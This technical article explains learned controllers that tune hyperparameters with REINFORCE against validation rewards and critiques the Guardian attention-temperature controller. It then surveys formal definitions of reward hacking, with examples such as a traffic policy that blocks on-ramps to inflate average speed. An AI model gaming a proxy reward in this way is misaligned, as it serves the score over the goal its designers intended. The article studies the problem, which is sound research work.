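# Learned controllers that tune hyperparameters against a shaped validation reward, and how they can come to serve the reward instead of the goal

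## How a learned controller adjusts a hyperparameter during training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to reduce its errors on a set of examples, as measured by a loss function. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary weight training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. An engineer usually picks a value, or a fixed schedule of values, for each hyperparameter before training begins.

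A learned controller is a small policy, often a network with a few dozen units, that adjusts a hyperparameter during a training run. It takes in measurements of the training process, outputs a new value for the hyperparameter, and receives a numerical reward. The network being trained is called the trainee. *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses roughly this vocabulary, and its experiments are a clear example of this setup.

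Learned controllers are attractive because the best hyperparameter setting changes during training. For example, large steps help early on but overshoot near a minimum. A hand-written schedule adjusts the learning rate by a formula, such as shrinking it by a tenth every fifty steps, regardless of how the run is going.

### Training, validation and test data

Engineers split the available examples into three sets. They use the training data to update the model's weights, and the validation data, which they keep out of those updates, to compare settings or decide when to stop. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate how the finished model will do on examples that played no part in making it. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Xu and colleagues used 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. In each run they kept the version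 of the trainee with the lowest validation loss and measured it once on the test set.

The validation set affects the weights indirectly, through choices that depend on it, although no gradient flows from it into the weights. A validation reward, meaning a reward computed from the trainee's loss or accuracy on held-out data, adds another indirect route, and one that is used often.

### The two loops

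The inner loop is ordinary training. At step $t$ the trainee's weights $w_t$ move against the gradient of the training loss $f$, by an amount that the learning rate $a_t$ scales:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - a_t \nabla f(w_t)$$

The outer loop sets $a_t$. In the 2019 experiments, it runs once for every ten steps of the inner loop. The controller, which has a single hidden layer of 32 units in its basic version, receives the current training and validation losses, the variance of the trainee's predictions and of the changes in them, the mean and variance of the last layer's weights, and the previous learning rate. It outputs a factor that multiplies the previous rate. Useful learning rates can be as small as a millionth, and Xu and colleagues expected that using the network's raw output as the rate would be very unstable. A full run of the trainee lasts 1,000 steps, so the controller makes about 100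 decisions. Each run is one episode, after which a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the controller's weights.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *AM-LFS*, write this kind of nesting as a single problem. Their hyperparameters $\theta$ determine the shape of the trainee's loss function $L_\theta$, and the reward $r$ is a score on the validation data:

$$\max_\theta \; r\big(w^*(\theta);\, D_{\text{val}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\theta) = \arg\min_w L_\theta(w;\, D_{\text{train}})$$

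The reward usually measures a partly trained network. The formula assumes that the inner training finishes before $\theta$ is scored, but Li and colleagues score it after one epoch, and the learning-rate controller acts after ten steps.

### The REINFORCE update

Calculating how the validation score changes with the controller's output requires differentiating through the training steps in between. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by trial and error. They draw an action at random, observe the reward, and make that action more or less likely next time. The basic rule is REINFORCE, from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992).

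Take a controller with one scalar output $y$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The derivative of the log-density with respect to $\mu$ is $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the update multiplies it by the reward $r$ minus a reference value $b$, the baseline:

$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the controller's own step size. If the draw did better than the baseline, the mean moves towards it; if it did worse, the mean moves away. (When a network computes $\mu$ from the observations, the chain rule carries the same update back into that network's weights.)

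Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Let $y$ be the factor that multiplies the learning rate, with $\mu = 1.00$, $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The current rate is 0.010, the controller draws 0.90, and the rate drops to 0.009. After ten training steps the validation loss is 1.95, so the reward, minus the loss, is −1.95. Recent rewards have averaged −2.00, which serves as the baseline. Then

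$$\Delta\mu = 0.01 \times 0.05 \times \frac{-0.10}{0.01} = -0.005$$

and the mean falls to 0.995. The controller now leans very slightly towards cutting the rate.

We can see what the baseline is for by computing both updates with and without it, assuming the equally likely draw of 1.10 would have led to a loss of 2.05.

| Factor drawn | Validation loss | Change in $\mu$, baseline −2.00 | Change in $\mu$, no baseline |
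|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.95 | −0.005 | +0.195 |
| 1.10 | 2.05 | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Average | 2.00 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

The average step is the same with or without the baseline. Without it, though, each single step is about forty times as large, and the good draw pushes the mean the wrong way because its reward of −1.95 is still negative. The controller would need a great many draws before the errors cancelled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradients and describes the gradient as easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance.

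The averages would agree with other numbers too, because the expected value of $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$ is zero. Subtracting $b$ times that quantity therefore changes nothing on average, provided $b$ does not depend on the draw. Sutton and Barto give the general proof in one line in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning.

The baseline can affect where the controller ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Williams also gives a rule for $\sigma$, under which a draw whose reward exceeds the baseline narrows the distribution if it fell within one standard deviation of the mean and widens it if it fell outside. In simulations with nonnegative rewards and no baseline, $\sigma$ could shrink to zero before $\mu$ had reached any local maximum of the reward, which stops exploration at a poor setting.

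Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. But a trainee's loss tends to fall during training whatever the controller does, so the average will lag behind the current reward, and mediocre draws late in the run will look good. Sutton and Barto recommend a baseline that varies with the state, typically a second network's estimate of the reward to come. To compare draws fairly, Li and colleagues train 32 copies of the same trainee for one epoch, each with its own draw of the hyperparameters, and rescale the 32 rewards to zero mean and unit variance. The best copy becomes the starting point for the next epoch. Their update for $\mu$ is the Gaussian rule above, averaged over the copies, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.2.

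Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that increases expected reward. The proof assumes that the process producing the rewards stays the same over time, which is questionable when the model the controller is tuning keeps changing. He had no general proof that REINFORCE converges.

### Learned controllers from 2016 to 2026

The first deep-learning versions used a different branch of reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each available action would bring. *Using Deep Q-Learning to Control Optimization Hyperparameters* (Hansen, 2016) trained such a network to adjust the step size. In the fuller of two versions, the network could halve the step size, double it, or accept the current step and continue. It took six measurements as input, including the current objective value and how closely successive search directions aligned.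 On small speech-sound classifiers, it found better solutions than classical line searches, which try out step sizes by a fixed rule. Hansen also tested rewards based on the change in loss from one step to the next, but rejected them because runs that finished badly could still score highly.

Fu (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Accelerating the Convergence Rate*, applied the same approach to a much larger image classifier. The controller could either cut the learning rate by 3% or reset it, and its reward came from the training loss. Fu acknowledged that such a reward "implicitly encourages the optimizee [the trainee] to overfit the training set", and used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, to counteract this.

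A year later, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2017) switched to an actor-critic method in *Reinforcement Learning for Learning Rate Control*. The actor network sets the learning rate at every step, and the critic network predicts the total future reward, where each step's reward is the drop in training loss. The 2019 controller, by a different Xu, kept the actor and critic but based each step's reward on validation loss instead. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which builds on REINFORCE and penalizes large changes to the policy in a single update.

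The 2019 results are decent evidence that a controller can help at small scale. Xu and colleagues compared the controller with the best of 48 hand-designed schedules on two image datasets and two network types. The controller's average test loss was lower in all four cases, and significantly lower in three. The largest gain was for a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where test accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of network barely improved, and its accuracy rounds to 91.9% with either method.

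More recent controllers vary in how they learn and in what they adjust. *HyperController* (Gornet, Kantaros and Sinopoli, 2025) adjusts hyperparameters while reinforcement-learning networks train, without using a policy gradient. It divides each hyperparameter's range into a grid of values, learns a linear prediction of the next reward from recent ones, and picks the value with the highest prediction, one hyperparameter at a time. It had the highest median reward in four of five test environments. *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost* (Atri, 2026) returns to plain REINFORCE and a small Gaussian policy for Guardian, a controller that adjusts how sharply a language model's attention focuses.

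*Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, September 2026) gives the policy a bigger decision, which is what optimization algorithm to run next and for how long. After training on 100 tasks, the policy was tested on 100 others, where it beat each individual optimizer in its portfolio at all but the smallest budgets. The tasks were benchmark functions with no validation set, so the result supports run-time control in general more than it supports controllers with a validation reward.

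### How this differs from other ways of tuning

Grid search tries every combination from a list of values, random search samples combinations, and Bayesian optimization picks each new trial using a statistical model fitted to earlier results. In their usual form, all three treat a training run as one trial and keep the configuration fixed throughout. Fu criticizes Bayesian optimization in particular for returning one learning rate for the entire run. REINFORCE can work that way too. For example, *Hyperparameter optimization with REINFORCE and Transformers* (2020) uses it with a baseline to propose whole configurations and scores each by validation accuracy. A controller, whatever algorithm it uses, acts inside the run on information from that run, and gets many rewards where grid search gets one final score per configuration. Gradient-based tuning can also produce a changing learning rate,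 by computing the derivative of the loss with respect to the hyperparameter. That gives a direction for each change without any random draws, but it needs a loss with a usable derivative, and differentiating back through a long run takes a lot of computation. In 2016, Fu judged one such method too slow to be practical. A controller can use any score, whether or not it has a usable derivative.

### The intended objective and the reward

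The freedom to use any score means that somebody has to choose one. What the designer wants, the intended objective, is a finished trainee with low loss on new data. If $w_T$ are the final weights and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example $z$, the aim is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{new data}}\big[\ell(w_T; z)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this during training. The final weights don't exist yet, and new data are by definition not to hand. A typical controller with a validation reward is instead trained to maximize

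$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\Big], \qquad r_k = -\hat{L}_{\text{val}}(w_k) + \text{any added terms}$$

where $w_k$ are the weights after the controller's $k$-th decision and $\hat{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on one particular validation set. This second quantity is a proxy, a measurable score standing in for the first. It looks at intermediate weights where the designer cares about final ones, and at a fixed sample where the designer cares about everything outside it. Designers may also add terms to make learning faster or steadier, which turns it into a shaped reward.

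Designers make these substitutions for practical reasons. Xu and colleagues write that the final validation loss "is what we really care about", but they use per-step rewards because the controller did better with them. In their experiments, the reward came from validation loss and average test loss also fell, so the proxy and the goal moved together. The update rule does not ensure this, because the designer's purpose enters it only through the number $r$.

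## A published example: the Guardian controller for attention temperature

Guardian is a controller whose reward adds two bonus terms to a validation loss. Atri presented it at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on efficient reasoning and posted the paper in March 2026, with the reward formula and the core of the code. The language model it controls has about 90 million parameters and is trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text.

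Guardian is based on the idea that language models often plateau late in training, when the learning rate is small and short bursts of progress are lost. Atri wanted a controller that would sharpen the model's attention while the validation loss was improving and relax it otherwise. Guardian runs only during training, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

### Attention temperature

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its attention layers give every visible token a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A temperature $t$ controls how uneven the weights are. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, write it as

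$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first gets 87% of the attention weight at temperature $t = 0.5$, 67% at $t = 1$ and 51% at $t = 2$. Raising the temperature therefore spreads attention more evenly across the tokens.

Some sharpening seems to help. Ram and colleagues trained models of 2.7 billion parameters with $t$ fixed at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. All four did better on average than the standard model, where $t = 1$, and 0.4 did best. They also tried letting the model learn its own temperature, but the temperature tended to drift so far from 1 that performance suffered, and they had to limit it. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports measurements on GPT-2, an older language model, that suggest one reason why very low values cause trouble. Below a temperature of 0.1, the sensitivity of the attention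 weights to small changes in the scores grows roughly as $1/t$. At temperatures of 1 and above, this sensitivity is about a hundred times lower, but attention is also less selective.

### What Guardian observes and changes

Guardian takes four numbers as input. The first is the current validation cross-entropy (CE), the usual loss for language models. The other three come from an unusual feature of the trainee, which assigns each token partial membership in a few "regimes", meant to capture patterns such as local or long-range attention. Membership entropy measures how evenly the tokens' memberships spread across the regimes. The saturation fraction is also computed from the memberships, but the text doesn't give its formula or define the fourth input, "gate delta".

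The policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units each and fewer than 5,000 parameters in total. It outputs a mean for each of three actions, and Guardian draws the actions from normal distributions whose standard deviations start at 1. The code multiplies the first action by 0.03 and adds the result to the attention temperature, which is kept within fixed limits. A typical step from the reported starting value of 0.68 would lead to 0.65 or 0.71. The other two actions change the penalty weights $\lambda_{\text{delta}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sat}}$ in steps about a third as large.

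In the printed code, these actions have a narrower effect than their names suggest. The temperature divides only a bias that the model adds to the ordinary attention scores, not the scores themselves. This bias favours pairs of positions whose tokens tend to share a regime. The code scales it to a standard deviation of 1, and dividing by a temperature of 0.68 raises the standard deviation to about 1.5. Lowering the temperature thus gives the bias more influence relative to the content of the text, rather than sharpening attention as a whole. Atri describes the temperature this way in one passage and as a control on sharpness in others. The code also declares the temperature a trainable parameter, so the ordinary optimizer may have been changing it too.

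The penalty weights matter even less. None of the printed code uses $\lambda_{\text{delta}}$. The other weight, $\lambda_{\text{sat}}$, scales a penalty for low membership entropy. With the reported coefficient of 0.02, that penalty is about 0.02 at most. The code adds it to a cross-entropy summed over every token in the batch, roughly 24,600 tokens at a loss of more than 5 each, so the penalty should make practically no difference to training.

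### The reward

The formula for Guardian's reward is

$$R = -\text{CE} + \lambda_1(\Delta\text{CE})_+ + \lambda_2\,\sigma(\cdot)$$

The first term is the negative of the validation loss. In the second, $\Delta\text{CE}$ is presumably the drop in validation loss since the last measurement, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This term therefore rewards improvements in proportion to their size but doesn't penalize setbacks. In the third, $\sigma$ is most likely the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

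The dot stands for the argument of $\sigma$, which the paper never specifies. Atri writes that the reward emphasizes "improvements that occur at already-low CE", so the argument may rise as the loss falls below some threshold, but that is a guess. The paper also doesn't give the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which are separate from the two penalty weights above, and the controller's code takes the reward as a precomputed input.

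These gaps matter because the weights determine what the controller learns. With invented values of $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, if the validation loss falls from 5.50 to 5.46 and $\sigma$ returns 0.6, the reward is $-5.46 + 0.04 + 0.30 = -5.12$. The two bonuses are small next to the loss. With $\lambda_1 = 50$, the same improvement would add a bonus of 2.00, and the size of the latest drop would matter far more than the level of the loss. Whether a policy could exploit such a bonus depends on unpublished numbers.

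### Whether the policy could learn from its reward

Guardian uses REINFORCE with an immediate reward and no baseline. The validation loss is above 5 throughout the reported results, so the reward is probably negative after every action, good or bad. A baseline would correct the noise this causes.

The printed code has a more serious problem. Guardian draws an action as $a = \mu + s\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. It then computes the log-probability of that action:

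$$\log p(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{s^2} + 2\log s + \log 2\pi\right]$$

REINFORCE needs the derivative of this expression with respect to $\mu$ with $a$ held fixed. But the code doesn't mark $a$ as fixed, so PyTorch, the library that computes the derivatives, also includes the effect of $\mu$ on $a$. Since $a - \mu$ always equals $s\varepsilon$, $\mu$ cancels out and its gradient is zero.

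This is a known problem, and Frank explains the same zero gradient in a PyTorch forum thread, *Strange behavior of log_prob when calculating gradient*. According to *Computing probabilities of a transformed distribution*, in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library ALF, the safest approach in policy-gradient code is always to detach the action (cut it off from the derivative calculation) before computing its probability.

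With this code, the reward can change only the width of the distribution. The derivative with respect to $\log s$ is −1 for every draw, so a negative reward widens the distribution by about 0.1% at each update at the default learning rate. The temperature would follow a random walk, plus any drift from the policy network's initial weights. If Guardian acted once in each of the 110 epochs at full step size, the random part alone would typically move the temperature about 0.3 from its starting point, unless it hit a limit first.

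The experiments may have used a corrected version. Atri says the listings are complete and runnable and cover the core code used in the runs, but did not release the rest of the training program. If the runs used the printed code, Guardian's policy never learned to choose better temperatures, and it couldn't have learned to game its reward either.

### The results on WikiText-2

Atri reports validation loss for a baseline and three successive additions to it.

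| Stage | Validation CE | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.850 | |
| Context game and regime alignment | 5.536 | −0.314 |
| Guardian and late-phase schedules | 5.455 | −0.081 |
| Selective weight averaging | 5.246 | −0.209 |

The "context game" adjusts how often training uses each context length, which is the number of tokens the model sees at once. Regime alignment produces the attention bias described above. The final loss corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) of 189.8.

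The stage that includes Guardian accounts for about 13% of the total improvement, but it also includes the late-phase schedules. In one of these, the learning rate stays flat at first and then declines to a floor, typically 5–10% of its peak. That change could easily lower the loss by itself. The paper has no run that uses the new schedules with Guardian switched off, which would be needed to separate the two effects. The paper also describes a scripted "baseline" schedule, in which the temperature rises during a warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. Comparing Guardian with this baseline would have been a good test of whether a learned policy beats a simple formula, but the paper reports no result for the baseline.

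*Continuum Attention* (Khadangi, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with discouraging results for learned temperatures. Khadangi trained small models on children's stories, using five random seeds for each setting. With standard attention and a context of 512 bytes, fixed temperatures of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 gave validation losses of 1.256, 1.175 and 1.210 nats per byte. A learned temperature that started at 0.30 gave 1.200, worse than keeping it fixed at 0.30. With a context of 192 bytes, the learned temperature did slightly better than the fixed one, at 1.026 against 1.030. With a new type of attention that Khadangi proposes, the fixed temperature did better at both lengths, by 0.004 and 0.001, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

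Ram and colleagues found something similar at a larger scale. After training on 315 billion tokens, their model with a constant temperature averaged 58.0% on seven language-understanding benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for the model with a learned temperature and 55.8% for the standard model.

Both studies learned the temperature by ordinary gradient descent on the training loss, so neither tests a controller with a validation reward. They do show that the choice of a constant temperature can matter as much as the whole Guardian stage. A GPT-2 token covers roughly four bytes of English, so Guardian's 0.081 per token is about 0.02 per byte. In Khadangi's experiments with standard attention, the best and worst fixed temperatures differed by 0.018 at the shorter context length and 0.081 at the longer one. The comparison is loose because Guardian's temperature acts only on the added bias, but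 a better constant might have done as well as the controller.

Random variation is another possible explanation. The paper describes its losses as averages over three seeds but doesn't report the spread. Elsewhere, it attributes the last two figures in the table to "our best runs".

#### Two explanations for the last step

Atri also gives two different explanations for the largest improvement after Guardian was added, a drop in loss from 5.455 to 5.246. Its ablation attributes the drop to selective weight averaging, which combines the weights from several points in training into one model. Its discussion of context length attributes the same drop to moving from 512 to 768 tokens. The table of running times suggests that both changed at once, since it lists the run without selective averaging at 512 tokens and the full run at 768, although the stated protocol is to match context length in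 all comparisons.

Either change could have helped. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), models with weight averaging needed, on average, 78% as many steps as a well-tuned baseline to reach their target scores on a set of standard training tasks. Context length can affect both what the model learns and how its loss is measured. The Guardian evaluation splits the validation text into chunks, and the model sees nothing from before the current chunk. In a 512-token chunk, one token in eight has fewer than 64 tokens before it, compared with one in twelve in a 768-token chunk. Longer chunks therefore give the model more context on average, which can lower the loss even if the model is no better at prediction.

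This effect can be large. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* evaluates the same GPT-2 model on the WikiText-2 test set in two ways. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate chunks and 16.44 with overlapping chunks, which give most tokens more context. This is a difference of 0.17 in cross-entropy.

But it probably doesn't explain most of Guardian's last step. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, trained the same model at different context lengths on a larger Wikipedia collection. Doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered the perplexity from 20.10 to 19.11 when they used separate chunks, a difference of 0.05 in cross-entropy. When they gave each token as much context as the model could take, the difference fell to 0.02. So about half of the apparent gain came from how they cut the text, but even the full 0.05 is only a quarter of the 0.209 in the Guardian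 ablation. The rest could come from the averaging, longer training contexts or some other difference between the runs.

### How the validation score enters the experiment

The same validation set plays several parts in Guardian's training and evaluation:

- Guardian receives the validation loss as an input, and again as the main part of its reward.
- Selective averaging uses it to decide which epochs to include. From epoch 60 on, an epoch counts only if the loss is in a useful range and has improved by a minimum amount.
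- Optuna, a program for automated hyperparameter search, tried out settings for the learning-rate schedule, the averaging threshold and Guardian itself. Atri doesn't name the score that Optuna used to compare them, but validation loss would be the usual choice.
- The headline result, 5.246, is a validation loss.

(The context game is an exception, since it adjusts the mix of lengths using training loss.)

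Each choice made with the validation set can favour a model that happens to suit those passages, so the loss on new text may well be higher than 5.246. WikiText-2 comes with a test set, and the printed code prepares it, but the results table has a dash in place of the test loss. The abstract on the NeurIPS website, where the paper is titled *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length-Aware Attention Priors*, also claims only a lower validation loss.

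The missing test loss matters more than it would in a large training run. The model has 90 million parameters and trains for 110 epochs, each with 73 steps, or about 1.8 million tokens. This much repetition of a small corpus gives the model ample opportunity to memorize its training data, which makes the validation set important for deciding which weights to keep.

### Over-tightening

The only failure Atri expects from the controller itself is over-tightening, where Guardian lowers the temperature so far that the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) saturate and the validation loss goes back up. According to the paper, the reward discourages this, and the policy relaxes the temperature when further sharpening stops helping.

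Setting the temperature too low, or over-tightening, can hurt performance in ordinary attention. In Khadangi's experiments, a temperature of 0.20 was worse than 0.30 at both context lengths, and Ram and colleagues saw performance fall when they let the learned temperature go too low. A reward based on validation loss should discourage over-tightening, because a rise in the loss lowers the reward. But Atri's evidence for this is a plot in which the temperature changes gradually over a training run. Atri doesn't compare the reward with a different one or show a run in which Guardian over-tightened and then recovered. A policy that had learned nothing could also produce a gradual curve, since each step is small by design.

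Over-tightening is also easier to catch, because it shows up in the score that the controller optimizes. Gaming would raise that score while the model got worse on new text. Atri neither measures gaming nor rules it out. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't rule it out either, because it concerns the shaped reward and not the loss on new data. A direct check would compare test losses with Guardian on and off, keeping the schedules, context length and averaging the same.

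## What counts as gaming for a controller of a single hyperparameter

A definition of gaming needs to cover mixed runs as well. For example, a controller might improve a model a great deal and then harm it slightly while the reward keeps rising. Researchers usually call the general phenomenon reward hacking, and their formal definitions differ on whether such a run counts.

The definitions start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Many of the key ideas come from earlier work by Donald Campbell (1969) and Charles Goodhart (1975), who was writing about UK monetary policy.

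### A quadratic example

Suppose the quality of the finished model depends on one hyperparameter $\tau$, such as an attention temperature, and the best value is 1:

$$J(\tau) = -(\tau-1)^2$$

The designer adds a bonus that grows with $\tau$, so the controller's reward is

$$R(\tau) = J(\tau) + 0.4\,\tau$$

Both formulas are invented. The slope of $R$ is $-2(\tau-1)+0.4$, which reaches zero at $\tau = 1.2$. A controller that starts at $\tau = 0.3$ and follows this slope in small steps will pass the best setting and stop at 1.2.

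| $\tau$ | Intended objective $J$ | Reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.37 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

The reward and the intended objective both rise up to 1.0. After that, the reward gains another 0.04 while the intended objective loses 0.04, or about 8% of its best improvement. The controller still finishes far ahead of where it began.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score went up at first and later came down. When they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve

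$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The quadratic example has the same form, since the gain in $J$ after moving a distance $x$ from 0.3 is $x(1.4 - x)$. With reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a controller learns, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. These experiments make the shape of the example plausible, but they involve reward models for text, not hyperparameters.

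### Reversed rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions, relative to an environment and a set of policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the two functions. The functions are hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

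$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal.

The main example is a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each at 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no reversal is possible. If it rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Small changes in the rooms' true values can also matter. A proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the other two rooms together,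 but the proxy still scores it lower.

#### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for many sets of policies, the only unhackable reward functions are those that are trivial, meaning they give every policy in the set the same value, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning they rank every pair of policies the same way. The theorem covers any set that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies. The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best.

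For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. Rewards are linear in the visit counts, so every non-trivial reward either always rises or always falls along that line. Any two such rewards must therefore rank all pairs of policies the same way or all pairs in opposite ways.

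The quadratic example shows how much the set of policies matters. Suppose the controller can choose only from four values of $\tau$.

| $\tau$ | $J$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 1.6 | −0.36 | 0.28 |

No row has a higher reward but a lower quality than another, so the bonus is harmless on this grid. Adding 1.0 to the grid makes the pair of reward and quality hackable, because 1.2 has the higher reward and 1.0 the higher quality. Letting the controller choose at random also makes the pair hackable, even without 1.0. A policy that picks 1.2 half the time and 1.6 the other half averages 0.36 in reward and −0.20 in quality. Always choosing 0.8 gives a lower reward, 0.28, but a higher quality, −0.04. Policy-gradient controllers draw their actions at random, so a coarse grid wouldn't protect them as it does a controller with fixed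 choices.

The definition applies to a temperature that can take any value, but the theorems strictly don't, because they assume finitely many states and actions. We can check the definition by comparing slopes. The slope of $J$ is $-2(\tau-1)$ and the slope of $R$ is 0.4 higher, so they have opposite signs exactly when $\tau$ is between 1.0 and 1.2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same test for finite problems and proves that slopes of opposite sign always produce a reversal there.

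#### How much weight a reversal should carry

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this for imperfect models of an environment, in which both gaps must exceed $\varepsilon$. Applied to fixed settings between 0.3 and 1.2, that version would exclude the example for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 or more. A wider range allows larger reversals. Moving from 0.3 to 1.9 raises $R$ by 0.32 and lowers $J$ by the same amount.

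A pair can also be hackable without anything having gone wrong. A controller that starts at 0.3 and stops at 0.9 has only improved results on the real goal, even though it has the same reward function as one that goes on to 1.2. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that could separate reasonable proxies from bad ones and mediocre results from harmful ones. They use a base policy for both purposes. In the notation of the quadratic example, a reward $R$ counts as a proxy for $J$ only if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

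$$\text{corr}_{\text{base}}(R, J) > 0$$

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for $R$ does worse than the base policy on the intended objective:

$$J(\pi_R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

They call the proxy itself hackable if a policy that maximizes $R$ meets this condition.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while cars waited on the ramps. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. In all five of their environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint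 made the true reward lower than the base policy's.

To apply this definition to the quadratic example, we have to choose a base policy in which $\tau$ varies, because otherwise the correlation is undefined. The table uses normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1 as base policies and compares each with the setting that maximizes the reward, $\tau = 1.2$, where $J = -0.04$.

| Base policy centred on | Average $J$ of base policy | Correlation of $R$ and $J$ | Reward hacking at 1.2? |
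|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.50 | 1.00 | No, the result is better |
| 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 1.1 | −0.02 | −0.33 | No, $R$ is not a proxy |

In the last row, moving from around 1.1 to 1.2 makes the model worse. But the reward and the objective already move in opposite directions near 1.1, so Laidlaw and colleagues would say that $R$ was never a reasonable proxy there.

#### Where the two definitions disagree

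If a proxy is hackable in Laidlaw's sense, the base policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy form a reversed pair under Skalse's definition (setting aside ties in the proxy). The converse fails, which is why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw's definition the less strict of the two. In the quadratic example with a start at 0.3, the pair of functions is hackable under Skalse's definition but not under Laidlaw's, because the controller's final setting beats the starting policy.

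The two definitions also differ on rewards that were never sensible. If the reward is $-J$, the pair is hackable under Skalse's definition, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues would call the reward a bad objective and exclude it.

They mainly object that, under the earlier definition, a proxy passes only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. This criticism is fair where policies choose actions at random, but it overlooks the finite sets of policies on which other unhackable proxies exist. Their own definition has a different weakness, since its verdict can change with the base policy, as it does in the table.

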